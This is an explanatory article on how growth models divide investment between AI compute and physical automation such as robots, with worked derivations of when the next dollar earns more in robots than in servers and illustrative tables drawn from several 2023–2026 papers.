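# Allocating capital between AI compute and physical automation

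## Two kinds of capital and how growth models divide investment between them

An economy that can automate work with artificial intelligence (AI) has to divide its investment between two kinds of capital, compute and physical automation. Compute is the stock of chips and the data centers that house, power and connect them. It does cognitive work, such as writing software, designing parts or answering customers. Physical automation is the stock of robots, automated factories and other machines that do physical work, such as digging, welding and assembly, without human labor. These machines can also build more machines. Economists analyze the choice with growth models, which are sets of equations for how output and the stock of equipment change as people save and invest. Much of the analysis concerns the crossover point, when an additional dollar starts to earn more in physical automation than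 in compute.

The date of that crossover affects how soon AI changes much outside data centers. Early spending on robots and factories would bring forward an industrial buildout, in which machines do more and more of the work of rapidly expanding factories, machinery, energy and robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, gives several reasons why the speed of this buildout matters, including that a country ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage and that the buildout would itself increase the supply of energy and compute.

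### What belongs in each stock

Compute includes servers and the cooling and electrical equipment in the buildings that house them. A driverless excavator is physical automation. All capital other than compute is also called conventional capital, which includes buildings, machinery, power plants and, in some models, robots.

Robots are hard to classify because they need compute to run, so it makes sense to count their parts separately. The body, with its motors, joints and sensors, is physical automation. The chips that run the control software are compute, whether they are inside the robot or in a data center. A firm that buys a working robot therefore buys both kinds of capital, and the price of the body alone understates the total cost.

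Chip factories (fabs), power plants and grid transformers are also hard to classify. Data centers depend on them, but they do no computing, so they count as physical capital that serves compute. A fab that ran without human workers would be physical automation that produces compute. This blurs the choice between the two kinds of capital a little, because someone who wants as much compute as possible in ten years may do better to build fabs and power plants now than to buy chips.

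Published models draw these lines in different places, which matters when comparing their results. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, counts fabs, chips and data centers as compute-related capital and puts all other equipment in one separate stock. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) uses "compute" for anything programmable, including robots. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) measures AI capital as effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Under this definition, better algorithms can increase the capital stock even if nobody buys more chips.

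Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, divide work by whether it requires physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching take a great deal of thought, but they count as physical because someone or something has to be in the room. That still leaves a lot of work for disembodied AI. Kording and Marinescu note that 60 percent of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

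### Returns and costs in small numbers

A workshop with $100 of compute and $100 of machines might produce $40 of goods a year. A production function gives the workshop's output for any combination of the two inputs. If that function is 0.4 times the square root of the product of compute and machines, one more dollar of either input raises yearly output by about 20 cents. The extra yearly output from one more dollar of a given kind of capital is called its marginal return.

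If the owner now quadruples compute to $400 and leaves the machines alone, output only doubles, to $80. The next dollar of compute brings in only 10 cents, while the next dollar of machines brings in 40. The falling return on compute is an example of diminishing returns, in which each addition of one input to a fixed amount of another yields less than the last. Kording gave an everyday example to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. A smarter person might restack a table of books faster, but hands can move only so quickly, and past some point more intelligence saves no time.

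How steeply the returns fall depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of compute leads the workshop to raise its ratio of compute to machines by about 5 percent. Inputs are called gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

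Most of the models use a production function that holds the elasticity of substitution constant. For the workshop, the function is Y = 0.4 × [(C^ρ + M^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ), where Y is output, C is compute, M is machines and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). The square-root rule is the special case where the elasticity is exactly 1. Each of the three workshops below started with $100 of each input and $40 of output, and its owner then quadrupled its compute.

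| Elasticity of substitution | Output after compute rises to $400 | Return on the next dollar of compute | Return on the next dollar of machines | Output with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $64 | 3 cents | 51 cents | $80 |
| 1 | $80 | 10 cents | 40 cents | no limit |
| 2 | $90 | 15 cents | 30 cents | no limit |

The last column shows why economists argue over whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below 1. If it is below 1 (gross complements), $100 of machines caps output at $80 however much compute the owner buys, while above 1 (gross substitutes) there is no cap. There is little direct evidence on how easily compute and physical capital substitute for each other. Kording and Marinescu use a value below 1 that other economists estimated for capital and labor in manufacturing, so their baseline depends on an analogy between AI and factory workers.

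The comparison depends on depreciation, the value equipment loses each year, as well as on marginal returns. The GATE model uses a depreciation rate of around 30 percent a year for compute, which covers both hardware failures and obsolescence. As the economist Brian Albrecht explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a graphics chip becomes less valuable through obsolescence because next year's model is better, and investors need compensation for that loss.

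The user cost of capital is what a unit of capital must earn each year to be worth buying. It is the sum of the return investors require, depreciation, and any expected fall in the capital's price. If the depreciation rate already includes obsolescence, the fall in price from better chips should not be counted again. Suppose investors require 5 percent. Then $100 of servers losing 30 percent of their value a year must earn $35, and $100 of machines losing 10 percent must earn $15. In the original workshop, both inputs returned 20 cents on the dollar. That is 5 cents more than the machine's user cost and 15 cents less than the server's, so the owner should buy the machine even though the two marginal returns are identical. The net return, after subtracting depreciation and price falls, is 10 percent on the machine and minus 10 percent on the server. An investor who can move money freely keeps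 shifting it toward the higher net return until the two are equal.

Adjustment costs are the extra expense of expanding a stock of capital quickly, for instance when buyers compete for the same few suppliers. They can hold back spending on an asset that would otherwise be well worth having.

### How labor becomes something to buy

In a textbook growth model the two inputs are capital and labor, and savers can add only to the capital. In the United States, population growth adds less than 1 percent a year to the labor supply, while capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2024 (Kording and Marinescu). Adding machines while the number of workers stays much the same brings diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that rich economies have kept growing anyway by making each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year.

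Extra factories are of little use without people to staff them, and "you cannot manufacture new workers," writes Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that this constraint is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of what they reinvest replaces worn-out equipment.

Economists call an input accumulable if people can increase it by reinvesting output. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that labor is the only main driver of production that people cannot accumulate, and that AI capable of substituting for workers would make labor accumulable too. The limiting case is full automation, in which machines can do every task that human workers do.

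Their simplest model makes the new choice explicit. Output is Y = A L^α K^(1−α), where L counts human and AI workers together, K is other capital, A is the level of technology and α, which they set at 0.7, is the weight on labor. People save a share s of output. They spend a fraction f of the savings on AI workers, at c dollars each, and the rest on other capital. Each year, before depreciation, the economy therefore gains

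- s × f × Y / c new AI workers, and
- s × (1 − f) × Y dollars of other capital.

The fraction f is the share of savings invested in AI workers. It is zero without AI, but when AI is available, someone has to choose its value. If output is $100, people save $20 and f is 0.7, then $14 goes to AI workers and $6 to everything else.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, growth in the model exceeds 30 percent a year once people save about a fifth of output, a saving rate well within historical experience. But c covers only compute and electricity, so the model in effect assumes that an AI worker can do physical work, such as laying bricks, without a body. Erdil and Besiroglu list the cost of capable robots among their open questions, and ask whether it will be higher or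 lower than the cost of the compute.

Trammell and Korinek include physical automation but don't treat AI compute as a separate kind of capital. In one of their models, owners of capital can hold it either as equipment for workers or as robots that do everything a worker does. They build no robots at first, because equipment earns more. Robots become worthwhile once equipment per worker exceeds the cost of a robot multiplied by α/(1 − α), where α now stands for the weight on equipment. If that weight is one third and a robot costs $200,000, the threshold is $100,000 of equipment per worker. If the robot costs $50,000, the threshold is $25,000. Cheaper robots therefore bring automation forward, but so does ordinary growth, because rising wages eventually make even expensive robots worthwhile.

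Neither model can locate the crossover between compute and physical automation, because each has a single substitute for labor. Locating it requires a model that treats thinking and acting as separate inputs. Growiec has built such models with two sets of co-authors. In the 2024 paper, output depends on hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. People and machines are substitutes within hardware, and human thinking and programs are substitutes within software, but hardware and software are complements. A ​successor paper, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), predicts that physical capital, including both compute and robots, will become the slowest-growing essential input once AI can do all the cognitive work.

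That prediction is about physical capital as a whole, so it does not show how to divide that capital between servers and robots. The 2024 equations do not show this either, because they count all compute as hardware and then count it again as the basis for software. Moving a dollar from ordinary machines into compute therefore raises software without reducing hardware. In practice, servers cannot do the physical work of the machines they replace, and a model has to account for this lost physical work before it can show when an economy has bought too much compute. The model in Kording and Marinescu comes closer. AI capital is used only to produce intelligence, other capital is used only to produce physical output, and the two products then combine into final goods.

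### Growth, welfare and profit

"How much should go into compute?" can mean at least three things, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another.

How to divide investment between the two kinds of capital may be a question of how fast the economy can grow. The maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output in the right proportions. Binder estimates it from US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. That economy makes machinery, materials and energy, so it excludes data centers that serve entertainment to consumers.

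The question may instead be about welfare. Economists answer it by modeling a social planner, a single decision-maker who allocates all output to maximize people's welfare over time. The planner gives up some growth so that people can consume sooner. In Binder's estimates, an economy that reinvests only half its output still doubles every 20 months. The planner in GATE likewise chooses saving, compute, research and other capital to maximize the present value of consumption.

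The split between the two kinds of capital may instead be a forecast of what private investors will do. They respond to profit, which can differ from an investment's value to society. Suppose a dollar of research into better chips adds 30 cents a year to the economy's output, but rivals copy the results and the firm that paid for it keeps only 10 cents. A dollar of robots adds 15 cents a year, all of which goes to the owner. A firm would then buy the robots, even though a planner would fund the research because it adds twice as much output.

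The GATE paper treats its planner's choices as a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive, and gives research spillovers of this kind as the main reason the forecast might overstate AI investment. It also acknowledges that a planner cannot represent market power or rivalry between AI companies. Rivalry may well cause the forecast to understate investment. Binder expects countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, even where a planner would let people consume more of it.

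## Investing until net returns are equal

Growth models can go wrong if they ignore that investors move money toward the higher net return. In *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, Heer and Irmen (2019) correct a model by the economist Klaus Prettner that has one kind of capital for automation and another for traditional machinery. They argue that savers can store wealth equally well in either, so both must earn the same rate of return. Prettner's model did not impose this condition, and Heer and Irmen conclude that its main results fail.

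The same condition determines how to divide investment. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where output is Y = A L^α K^(1−α), the fraction f of investment that goes to AI workers should equal α, the weight on labor. They set α to 0.7, so 70 percent of investment should go to compute and 30 percent to everything else.

### Why the best fraction is α

The derivation is easiest if we ignore depreciation and assume AI already does nearly all the work. L is then the number of AI workers. Each costs c dollars, so together they represent M = cL dollars of compute. As before, people save a share s of output.

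If f stays constant for long enough, the two stocks settle into the same proportions as the investment flowing into them. Compute becomes a fraction f of total capital W, and other capital the remaining 1 − f. Substituting M = fW and K = (1 − f)W into the production function gives

Y = (A / c^α) × f^α × (1 − f)^(1−α) × W.

Doubling W doubles output, so returns no longer diminish as the economy expands. Total capital grows by sY dollars a year, which makes the growth rate

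g = sY / W = s × (A / c^α) × f^α × (1 − f)^(1−α).

The choice of f affects only the last two factors. The logarithm of their product is α ln f + (1 − α) ln(1 − f), and its slope is α/f − (1 − α)/(1 − f). The slope is positive when f is below α and negative when f is above it, so growth peaks at f = α.

Comparing returns gives the same result. One more dollar of compute adds αY/M to yearly output, and one more dollar of other capital adds (1 − α)Y/K. These are equal when M/K = α/(1 − α), which is the ratio that f = α produces.

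To estimate growth, Erdil and Besiroglu fit A to the 2019 US economy, which had output of about $20 trillion a year, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. This gives A ≈ 2,337. At $15,000 per AI worker, a balanced economy produces about $1.51 a year for each dollar of capital, and saving 20 percent of output yields growth of about 30 percent. Growth falls only a little when the split is moderately different from the best one. It is still 28 percent if f is 0.5 and 26 percent if f is 0.9, though it drops to 22 percent if f is 0.3.

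The price of an AI worker matters a great deal for growth but does not appear in the rule for f. If the price halves, the same dollars buy twice as many AI workers, but the best way to divide the dollars does not change.

The $15,000 figure looks too low. The model needs the price of adding one AI worker to the stock, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the cost of one year of work by dividing the cost of a chip and its energy by all the computing the chip does in three years. On their figures, $30,000 for a chip and $30,000 for energy buy the work of 1.6 people for three years, or about $37,500 per AI worker. At that price, saving 20 percent of output yields growth of about 16 percent.

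### Starting with almost no compute

An economy that has just developed such AI has many buildings and machines but very little compute. With $70 trillion of other capital, a 70/30 split between compute and other capital requires about $163 trillion of compute. Nobody can turn a steel mill into a data center, so the ratio can change only through new investment or wear. As long as the next dollar of compute earns more than the next dollar of other capital, all new investment should go to compute.

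Taken literally, the production function makes the early returns implausibly high. With $1 trillion of compute, $70 trillion of other capital and no human workers, output would be about $10 trillion a year. Another dollar of compute would add $7 a year to output, while another dollar of other capital would add 4 cents. As compute approached zero, its return would rise without limit.

People already do the work that AI workers would do. At $15,000 per AI worker, matching 180 million human workers would take $2.7 trillion of compute, so the economy starts as if it already had that much. The first dollar of actual compute then adds about $5.19 a year, while the next dollar of other capital adds 8.6 cents. The $5.19 figure also follows from wages and prices, because in this model one more worker raises US output by about $78,000 a year, and an AI worker who does the same costs $15,000.

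Putting all investment into compute from then on, at a saving rate of 20 percent and with no depreciation, produces this path:

| Years elapsed | Stock of compute | Yearly output | Return on the next dollar of compute | Return on the next dollar of other capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20 trillion | $5.19 | $0.09 |
| 1.3 | $10 trillion | $59 trillion | $3.26 | $0.25 |
| 3.2 | $50 trillion | $160 trillion | $2.13 | $0.69 |
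| 4.5 | $100 trillion | $255 trillion | $1.74 | $1.09 |
| 5.5 | $161 trillion | $353 trillion | $1.51 | $1.51 |

Human labor lowers the returns at the start but barely changes the end point, since it replaces only $2.7 trillion of the $163 trillion. In the last column, the return on other capital rises almost eighteenfold although nobody adds any, because each building and machine has more and more workers to use it. The returns therefore cross partly because the return on compute falls and partly because the return on other capital rises. After that, investment splits 70/30.

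The table is not a forecast. The final stock would run about 10.7 billion AI workers, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million at most. They acknowledge ignoring the effect of demand on the price of computation. If chips became more expensive as people bought more of them, the return on compute would fall sooner and investment in other capital would start earlier.

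The order of purchases is less sensitive to the assumptions than the dates are. At $37,500 per AI worker, the first dollar of compute still earns about $2.07 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention a higher estimate of the brain's computation, which would raise the cost per worker to about $150,000. The first dollar would then earn 52 cents a year, still six times the return on other capital. These results all assume AI that can do any job a person does.

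In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) adds human labor to the same kind of production function and finds three regions. An economy with little capital uses no AI, because conventional equipment for its workers earns more. Past a threshold, AI capital and conventional capital grow in a fixed ratio, and the return on capital stays constant. Eventually data, compute or organization limits how much AI the economy can use, and returns diminish again. The 70/30 rule holds only in the middle region.

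With Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers, the lower threshold is about $6,400 of other capital per worker. The United States has roughly $390,000 per worker, so it passed the threshold long ago and lacked only the AI. Caballero's model lets firms move existing capital freely between the two uses, so it has no period in which all investment goes to compute. Caballero does not estimate the upper limit, and the paper's figures are illustrative.

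### When compute wears out faster than robots

Servers lose value faster than most machines, so equal marginal returns are no longer enough. Let K now stand for robots, with the same weights of 0.7 on compute and 0.3 on robots. If r is the net return that both assets must earn, and δ_M and δ_K are their depreciation rates, the two user costs per dollar are r + δ_M for compute and r + δ_K for robots. Owners buy each asset until its marginal return has fallen to its user cost:

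- αY/M = r + δ_M
- (1 − α)Y/K = r + δ_K

Dividing one condition by the other gives the best ratio of the two stocks:

M/K = α/(1 − α) × (r + δ_K)/(r + δ_M).

Faster depreciation thus leads owners to hold less compute. But they also have to replace more of it. In an economy growing at rate g, gross investment, which includes replacement, is (g + δ_M)M for compute and (g + δ_K)K for robots. The ratio of these two amounts is

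f/(1 − f) = α/(1 − α) × (g + δ_M)/(r + δ_M) × (r + δ_K)/(g + δ_K).

If people reinvest everything, the correction terms cancel. Output equals the combined earnings of the two stocks, (r + δ_M)M + (r + δ_K)K, and investment equals (g + δ_M)M + (g + δ_K)K. When investment equals output, g must equal r, and f again equals α because the smaller stock of compute exactly offsets its larger replacement needs.

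Once people consume part of output, the growth rate g falls below the net return r. Less of gross investment then goes to growth and more to replacement, so a larger share goes to the capital that wears out fastest. The table below assumes a net return of 20 percent and annual depreciation of 18 percent for compute and 5 percent for robots. The user costs are therefore 38 cents per dollar of compute and 25 cents per dollar of robots. Compute makes up 61 percent of the combined stock in every row.

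| Growth rate | Share of output reinvested | Compute's share of gross investment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 70% |
| 10% | 70% | 74% |
| 5% | 54% | 78% |
| 0% | 39% | 85% |

A stagnant economy therefore devotes a larger share of its investment to compute than a booming one, just to maintain its existing stock. The effect is smaller for an economy in the middle of a buildout. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, includes a case in which consumption lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2. If consumption slowed the economy in the table by the same proportion, it would grow at about 11 percent, and compute would receive about 74 percent of investment.

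The 5 percent depreciation rate for robots may be too low. In the US data behind the same estimates, equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and only structures depreciate much more slowly, at 2 to 4 percent. If robots depreciated at 15 percent a year, compute's share of investment at 10 percent growth would be 71 percent, almost the same as under the simple rule.

If the saving rate is fixed and growth is the only aim, f = α remains the best choice however unequal the depreciation rates are. On a balanced path, (g + δ_M)^α × (g + δ_K)^(1−α) equals s × (A/c^α) × f^α × (1 − f)^(1−α), so growth is highest when f maximizes the right-hand side. But this split leaves compute with a higher net return than robots whenever people consume some of their output. Moving a dollar from robots to compute would then leave growth almost unchanged and allow more consumption, so both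 private investors and a social planner would do it.

### Expected price falls

User cost also includes any expected fall in price, and computing hardware has been getting cheaper fast. Erdil and Besiroglu cite hardware prices that halve about every two and a half years, a fall of 24 percent a year. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a macroeconomic estimate of US AI production, points to a similar figure. Spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025 and raw capacity by more than 200 percent, so spending per unit of capacity fell by roughly 20 percent a year.

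If the 18 percent depreciation in the example covers only failures and retirements, an expected price fall of 20 percent a year raises the user cost of compute from 38 to 58 cents. With the net return still at 20 percent, compute drops from 61 to 50 percent of the combined stock. But at 5 percent growth, its share of gross investment rises from 78 to 81 percent, because owners must keep replacing the value lost to price cuts. If buyers also expect robots to become 10 percent cheaper each year, the user cost of robots rises from 25 to 35 cents. Compute then rises to 58 percent of the stock, and its share of investment falls to 75 percent.

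Last year's fall in robot prices lets a buyer get more robots for the same money, but a further fall expected next year is a reason to own fewer now, even if the robots are already good enough to use.

### How quickly the split can change

Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, studies an economy with two assets, conventional capital and AI capacity. AI capacity raises productivity throughout the economy and produces digital services at low marginal cost. Its hardware becomes obsolete much faster than conventional capital, so keeping the stock constant takes heavy replacement spending. After calibrating the model to advanced economies, Rice finds that when a disturbance pushes AI capacity away from its long-run level, half the gap closes in about seven quarters. Conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

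At that speed, three-quarters of a gap in AI capacity would close in three and a half years. Overinvestment in physical capital takes much longer to undo than overinvestment in compute. In the example where compute depreciates at 18 percent a year and robots at 5 percent, owners who stopped buying both would lose half their compute in about three and a half years but would take more than thirteen years to lose half their robots. Investors who are unsure about the right split therefore have some reason to err toward compute.

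Rice also finds that modest changes in gross spending can cause large swings in measured AI investment while the underlying stock changes little. One year of very high or very low chip purchases is therefore poor evidence that the balance between the two stocks has shifted.

In the policy results, the stock of AI capacity is sensitive to user cost. Cutting the depreciation of AI hardware by two percentage points a quarter raises welfare as much as a 0.36 percent increase in consumption would. A compute tax of the same size shrinks the long-run stock of AI capacity by about a fifth. With output held fixed, the user-cost formula gives the same decline for a 25 percent rise in the user cost of compute.

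Rice's speeds describe how an economy like today's returns to its long-run path, which is much more gradual than a sixtyfold expansion of effective labor. Expanding either stock that quickly would incur adjustment costs, which *GATE* includes. Robots may also adjust faster than Rice's conventional capital if they wear out sooner than buildings.

### Where the rule stops applying

The fraction f stays constant only because the production function holds each input's share of output constant. If compute and physical capital are complements, the return on compute falls faster as its stock grows. Automation can also change the shares over time. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and finds that the best rate of AI investment first falls and later rises. The rate falls at first because early AI spending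 mainly speeds up research, where ideas become harder to find. It rises later because capital earns a larger share of income as AI gradually automates more tasks.

Statistics may eventually show which way the shares are moving. In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the spread of AI through AI capital's share of income and the rate of change in its rental price (roughly its user cost). They warn that cloud computing makes both hard to measure.

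The rule also treats new capital as productive as soon as someone pays for it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that delays of a few years would reduce growth to about 60 percent of what it would be without them. If factories take longer to complete than data centers, delays would also affect how capital should be split between the two.

This model's most serious problem for choosing between compute and robots is that its AI workers need no bodies. In *Robotic versus traditional capital complementarity and economic growth*, Bucci, Prettner and Saadaoui (2025) ask how a fully automated economy should divide its investment, but their "robotic capital" includes both AI and industrial robots. A rule for that category, like Erdil and Besiroglu's 70 percent, covers servers and robots together.

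Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of a state-of-the-art industrial robot, such as a spot welder, at around $100,000. For a rough calculation, suppose 40 percent of jobs are physical and each needs one such robot, so the average AI worker costs $15,000 in compute and $40,000 in robots. The 70 percent of investment that goes to AI workers then splits into 19 percent for compute and 51 percent for robots, and the other 30 percent goes to other capital. Growth at a 20 percent saving rate drops from 30 percent to about 12 percent. If robots cost $10,000 instead, compute gets 55 percent of investment and robots get 15 percent.

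## How scarce physical capital lowers the return on compute

Adding a robot to each of Erdil and Besiroglu's AI workers changes how investment should be divided, but it still assumes a fixed amount of compute per robot. Real investors can buy far more of one than of the other. Kording and Marinescu model an economy where that happens and where final goods need the output of both an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Intelligence therefore becomes less valuable as it grows more abundant relative to physical output, an effect they call intelligence saturation.

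### The two-sector model

In the model, final output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector and τ is the weight on physical output. As in the workshop example, ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution, here written σ, through ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Workers and capital produce both inputs:

- P = [aK_P^ρ + (1 − a)L_P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where K_P is physical capital, L_P is the number of workers in the physical sector and a is the weight on capital.
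- I = [m^(1−q)K_I^q + (1 − m)^(1−q)L_I^q]^(θ/q), where K_I is AI capital, L_I is the number of workers in the intelligence sector, m is the fraction of intelligence tasks that AI performs and q reflects how easily one such task replaces another.

The exponent θ is slightly below 1, so doubling AI capital and workers together does not quite double intelligence. As m rises, workers move to the physical sector. When m reaches 1, they have all moved, and intelligence is K_I^θ.

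Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 both between the two sectors and between physical capital and workers. They take θ = 0.94 from estimates for professional services. The total workforce is 1, physical capital is 1.38 and AI capital starts at 9. They choose the two weights, τ = 0.2 and a = 0.7, for illustration.

Their simulations focus on wages. If AI capital stays at 9 while AI takes over more tasks, wages first rise and then fall. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise until they level off, and if it doubles every two years, they rise more slowly. These runs hold physical capital constant. This exaggerates how slowly it grows, but not by much, since US capital input takes about 21 years to double at its average growth rate since 1987.

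### Where output stops rising

If P is constant and the elasticity is below 1, output cannot exceed τ^(1/ρ) × P, however much AI capital the economy has. At the baseline values, once all workers are in the physical sector, P is 1.24 and maximum output is 13.9. The table applies the equations to an economy that has automated all intelligence tasks.

| AI capital | Output | Gain from 1% more AI capital | Gain from 1% more physical capital | Value of AI capital, relative to physical capital, at which a dollar of each earns the same |
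|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.4 | 0.51% | 0.30% | 1.7 |
| 90 | 9.6 | 0.20% | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| 900 | 12.6 | 0.06% | 0.61% | 0.09 |
| Unlimited | 13.9 | 0% | 0.65% | 0 |

The first tenfold increase in AI capital more than doubles output, while the next adds only 31 percent. If AI capital doubles every six months, each tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Meanwhile, the other capital becomes more productive even though the amount of it doesn't grow, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

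The last column gives the investment rule that these gains imply, before depreciation. When AI capital is 90, a dollar of it earns more than a dollar of physical capital only if the AI stock is worth less than 40 percent of the physical stock. At 900, the threshold is 9 percent. Nine percent of the $70 trillion of US capital in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation would still be more than $6 trillion of AI capital. Compute can therefore remain a good investment even when saturation is well advanced, provided that compute has become cheap enough.

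The ceiling on output depends heavily on the weights that Kording and Marinescu picked for illustration. With τ at 0.2, output can roughly triple from its level at 9 units of AI capital. With τ at 0.35 it can only double, and with τ at 0.1 it can rise sevenfold. All three values are in the range that Kording and Marinescu test.

The elasticity matters even more. Raising it from 0.5 to roughly 0.9, the top of their range, raises the ceiling from about 6 to about 12 million. Intelligence and physical output are still complements at 0.9, but no plausible amount of compute would bring the economy near the limit, so the ceiling matters in practice only if the elasticity is well below 1.

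Physical capital saturates too, because in this model machines need workers to operate them. Doubling physical capital raises the ceiling from 13.9 to 21, and unlimited physical capital raises it to 68. Exceeding 68 would require robots that replace physical workers, which Kording and Marinescu exclude on the grounds that robots get cheaper much more slowly than AI. They suggest that if robots became good and cheap enough, the model's intelligence and physical sectors could be relabeled as machine and human sectors.

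This limits how far their policy advice applies to physical automation. They recommend investing in physical capital, and slowing the automation of intelligence tasks to allow time for it, because workers displaced from offices will earn more if they have plenty of equipment. When they double physical capital in the simulation, wages rise faster and peak higher. They suggest subsidizing capital in construction and hospitality, which they consider easier to target than a tax on AI. A robot that replaces a builder would raise output but could lower the builder's wage, so the advice supports investment in cranes and hotels more clearly than investment in robots. The case for investors depends instead on the returns in the table, which rise for any capital that increases physical output.

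### Deriving the crossover point

The crossover is easiest to derive with equal weights on intelligence and physical output:

Y = [(I^ρ + P^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ).

One more unit of intelligence adds ½ × Y^(1−ρ) × I^(ρ−1) to output. One more unit of physical output adds ½ × Y^(1−ρ) × P^(ρ−1). Dividing the first expression by the second cancels everything except the two quantities, and since ρ − 1 = −1/σ, the relative return on intelligence is

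(I/P)^(−1/σ).

If σ is 0.5, doubling intelligence relative to physical output cuts its relative return to a quarter, and, like the workshop, an economy that starts with equal amounts of both can at most double its output by adding intelligence alone. If σ is 2, the same doubling cuts the relative return only to 71 percent, but the return still falls toward zero as intelligence accumulates. A crossover therefore occurs even when the two inputs are good substitutes, but it takes much more intelligence to reach.

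Investors care about returns per dollar. Suppose each unit of compute yields one unit of intelligence and costs p_I, while each unit of physical capital yields one unit of physical output and costs p_P. The return on a dollar of compute relative to a dollar of physical capital is then (I/P)^(−1/σ) × p_P/p_I. Setting this equal to 1 gives the crossover:

I/P = (p_P/p_I)^σ.

The next table shows the crossover for an economy with 100 units of physical capital that cost $1 each.

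| Elasticity σ | Price of a unit of compute | Units of compute at the crossover | Value of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 cents | 200 | $50 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 cents | 400 | $25 |
| 1 | 25 cents | 400 | $100 |
| 1 | 6.25 cents | 1,600 | $100 |
| 2 | 25 cents | 1,600 | $400 |
| 2 | 6.25 cents | 25,600 | $1,600 |

Cheaper compute postpones the crossover because each dollar buys more of it. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between compute and machines is 0.5, and an owner with 200 units of compute has just reached the crossover at a price of 25 cents per unit. If the price drops to 6.25 cents, the next dollar of compute earns four times as much as the next dollar of machines, so the owner should go back to buying only compute until the stock reaches 400 units.

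When compute and machines are complements, the owner spends only $12.50 on those 200 extra units before machines are again worth buying. When they are substitutes, the owner in the same position would have 1,600 units and would spend another $1,500 on compute before returning to machines. Falling compute prices thus shrink compute's share of total capital when σ is below 1 and enlarge it when σ is above 1.

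Falling compute prices move the crossover to a higher ratio of compute to physical capital. The economy gets closer to it only if that ratio grows more than σ times as fast as the price of compute falls. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. At their elasticity of 0.6, the ratio must then double in less than ten months. If it doubles every six months, the relative return on a dollar of compute falls by 37 percent each half-year. If it doubles only every two years, the relative return rises fivefold in that time.

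Depreciation makes the crossover come at a smaller quantity, because user cost replaces purchase price in the formula. The earlier example had user costs of 35 cents per dollar of servers and 15 cents per dollar of machines. With those costs and a compute price of 25 cents, the crossover falls from 200 units to 131 for an elasticity of 0.5, and from 1,600 to 294 for an elasticity of 2.

After the crossover, the best plan is to expand compute and physical capital together, because each added machine raises the return on compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling physical capital quadruples compute's relative return. As the physical stock grows, the ceiling rises with it.

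### Robots and servers as separate stocks

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) treats robots and AI compute as separate stocks that compete for the same investment. One production cluster combines robots with routine workers, and the other combines compute with cognitive workers. The elasticity of substitution is 0.6 between capital and workers within each cluster and 1.2 between the two clusters. Robots and compute are therefore mild substitutes, whereas intelligence and physical output are complements in Kording and Marinescu's baseline.

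Robots and compute each start as half of total capital. Each period, the split of new investment moves up to a quarter of the way toward the one that would equalize net returns. This prevents investment from flipping between all robots and all compute. Robots depreciate at 5 percent a period and compute at 18 percent. Automation of routine work starts in period 60 and reaches about 95 percent of tasks. Automation of cognitive work starts in period 110, moves faster and reaches about 99 percent.

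Wossnig built the model to compare taxes and does not report how the split between compute and robots evolves from its 50/50 start. The model's parameters imply roughly where it should end up. In the mature economy, competition drives the net return on capital to about zero, so each asset earns only enough to cover its depreciation. If machines did all the work in both clusters, the ratio of compute to robots would be (0.05/0.18)^1.2, or about 0.21. Compute would fall from half of the combined stock to 18 percent, but would still take 44 percent of investment because it needs replacing more often than robots do.

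Wossnig also assumes that the owners of AI models charge a license fee equal to a quarter of the value that the cognitive cluster adds. The fee lowers what server owners can earn, and including it in the same calculation reduces compute to 13 percent of the stock and 35 percent of investment.

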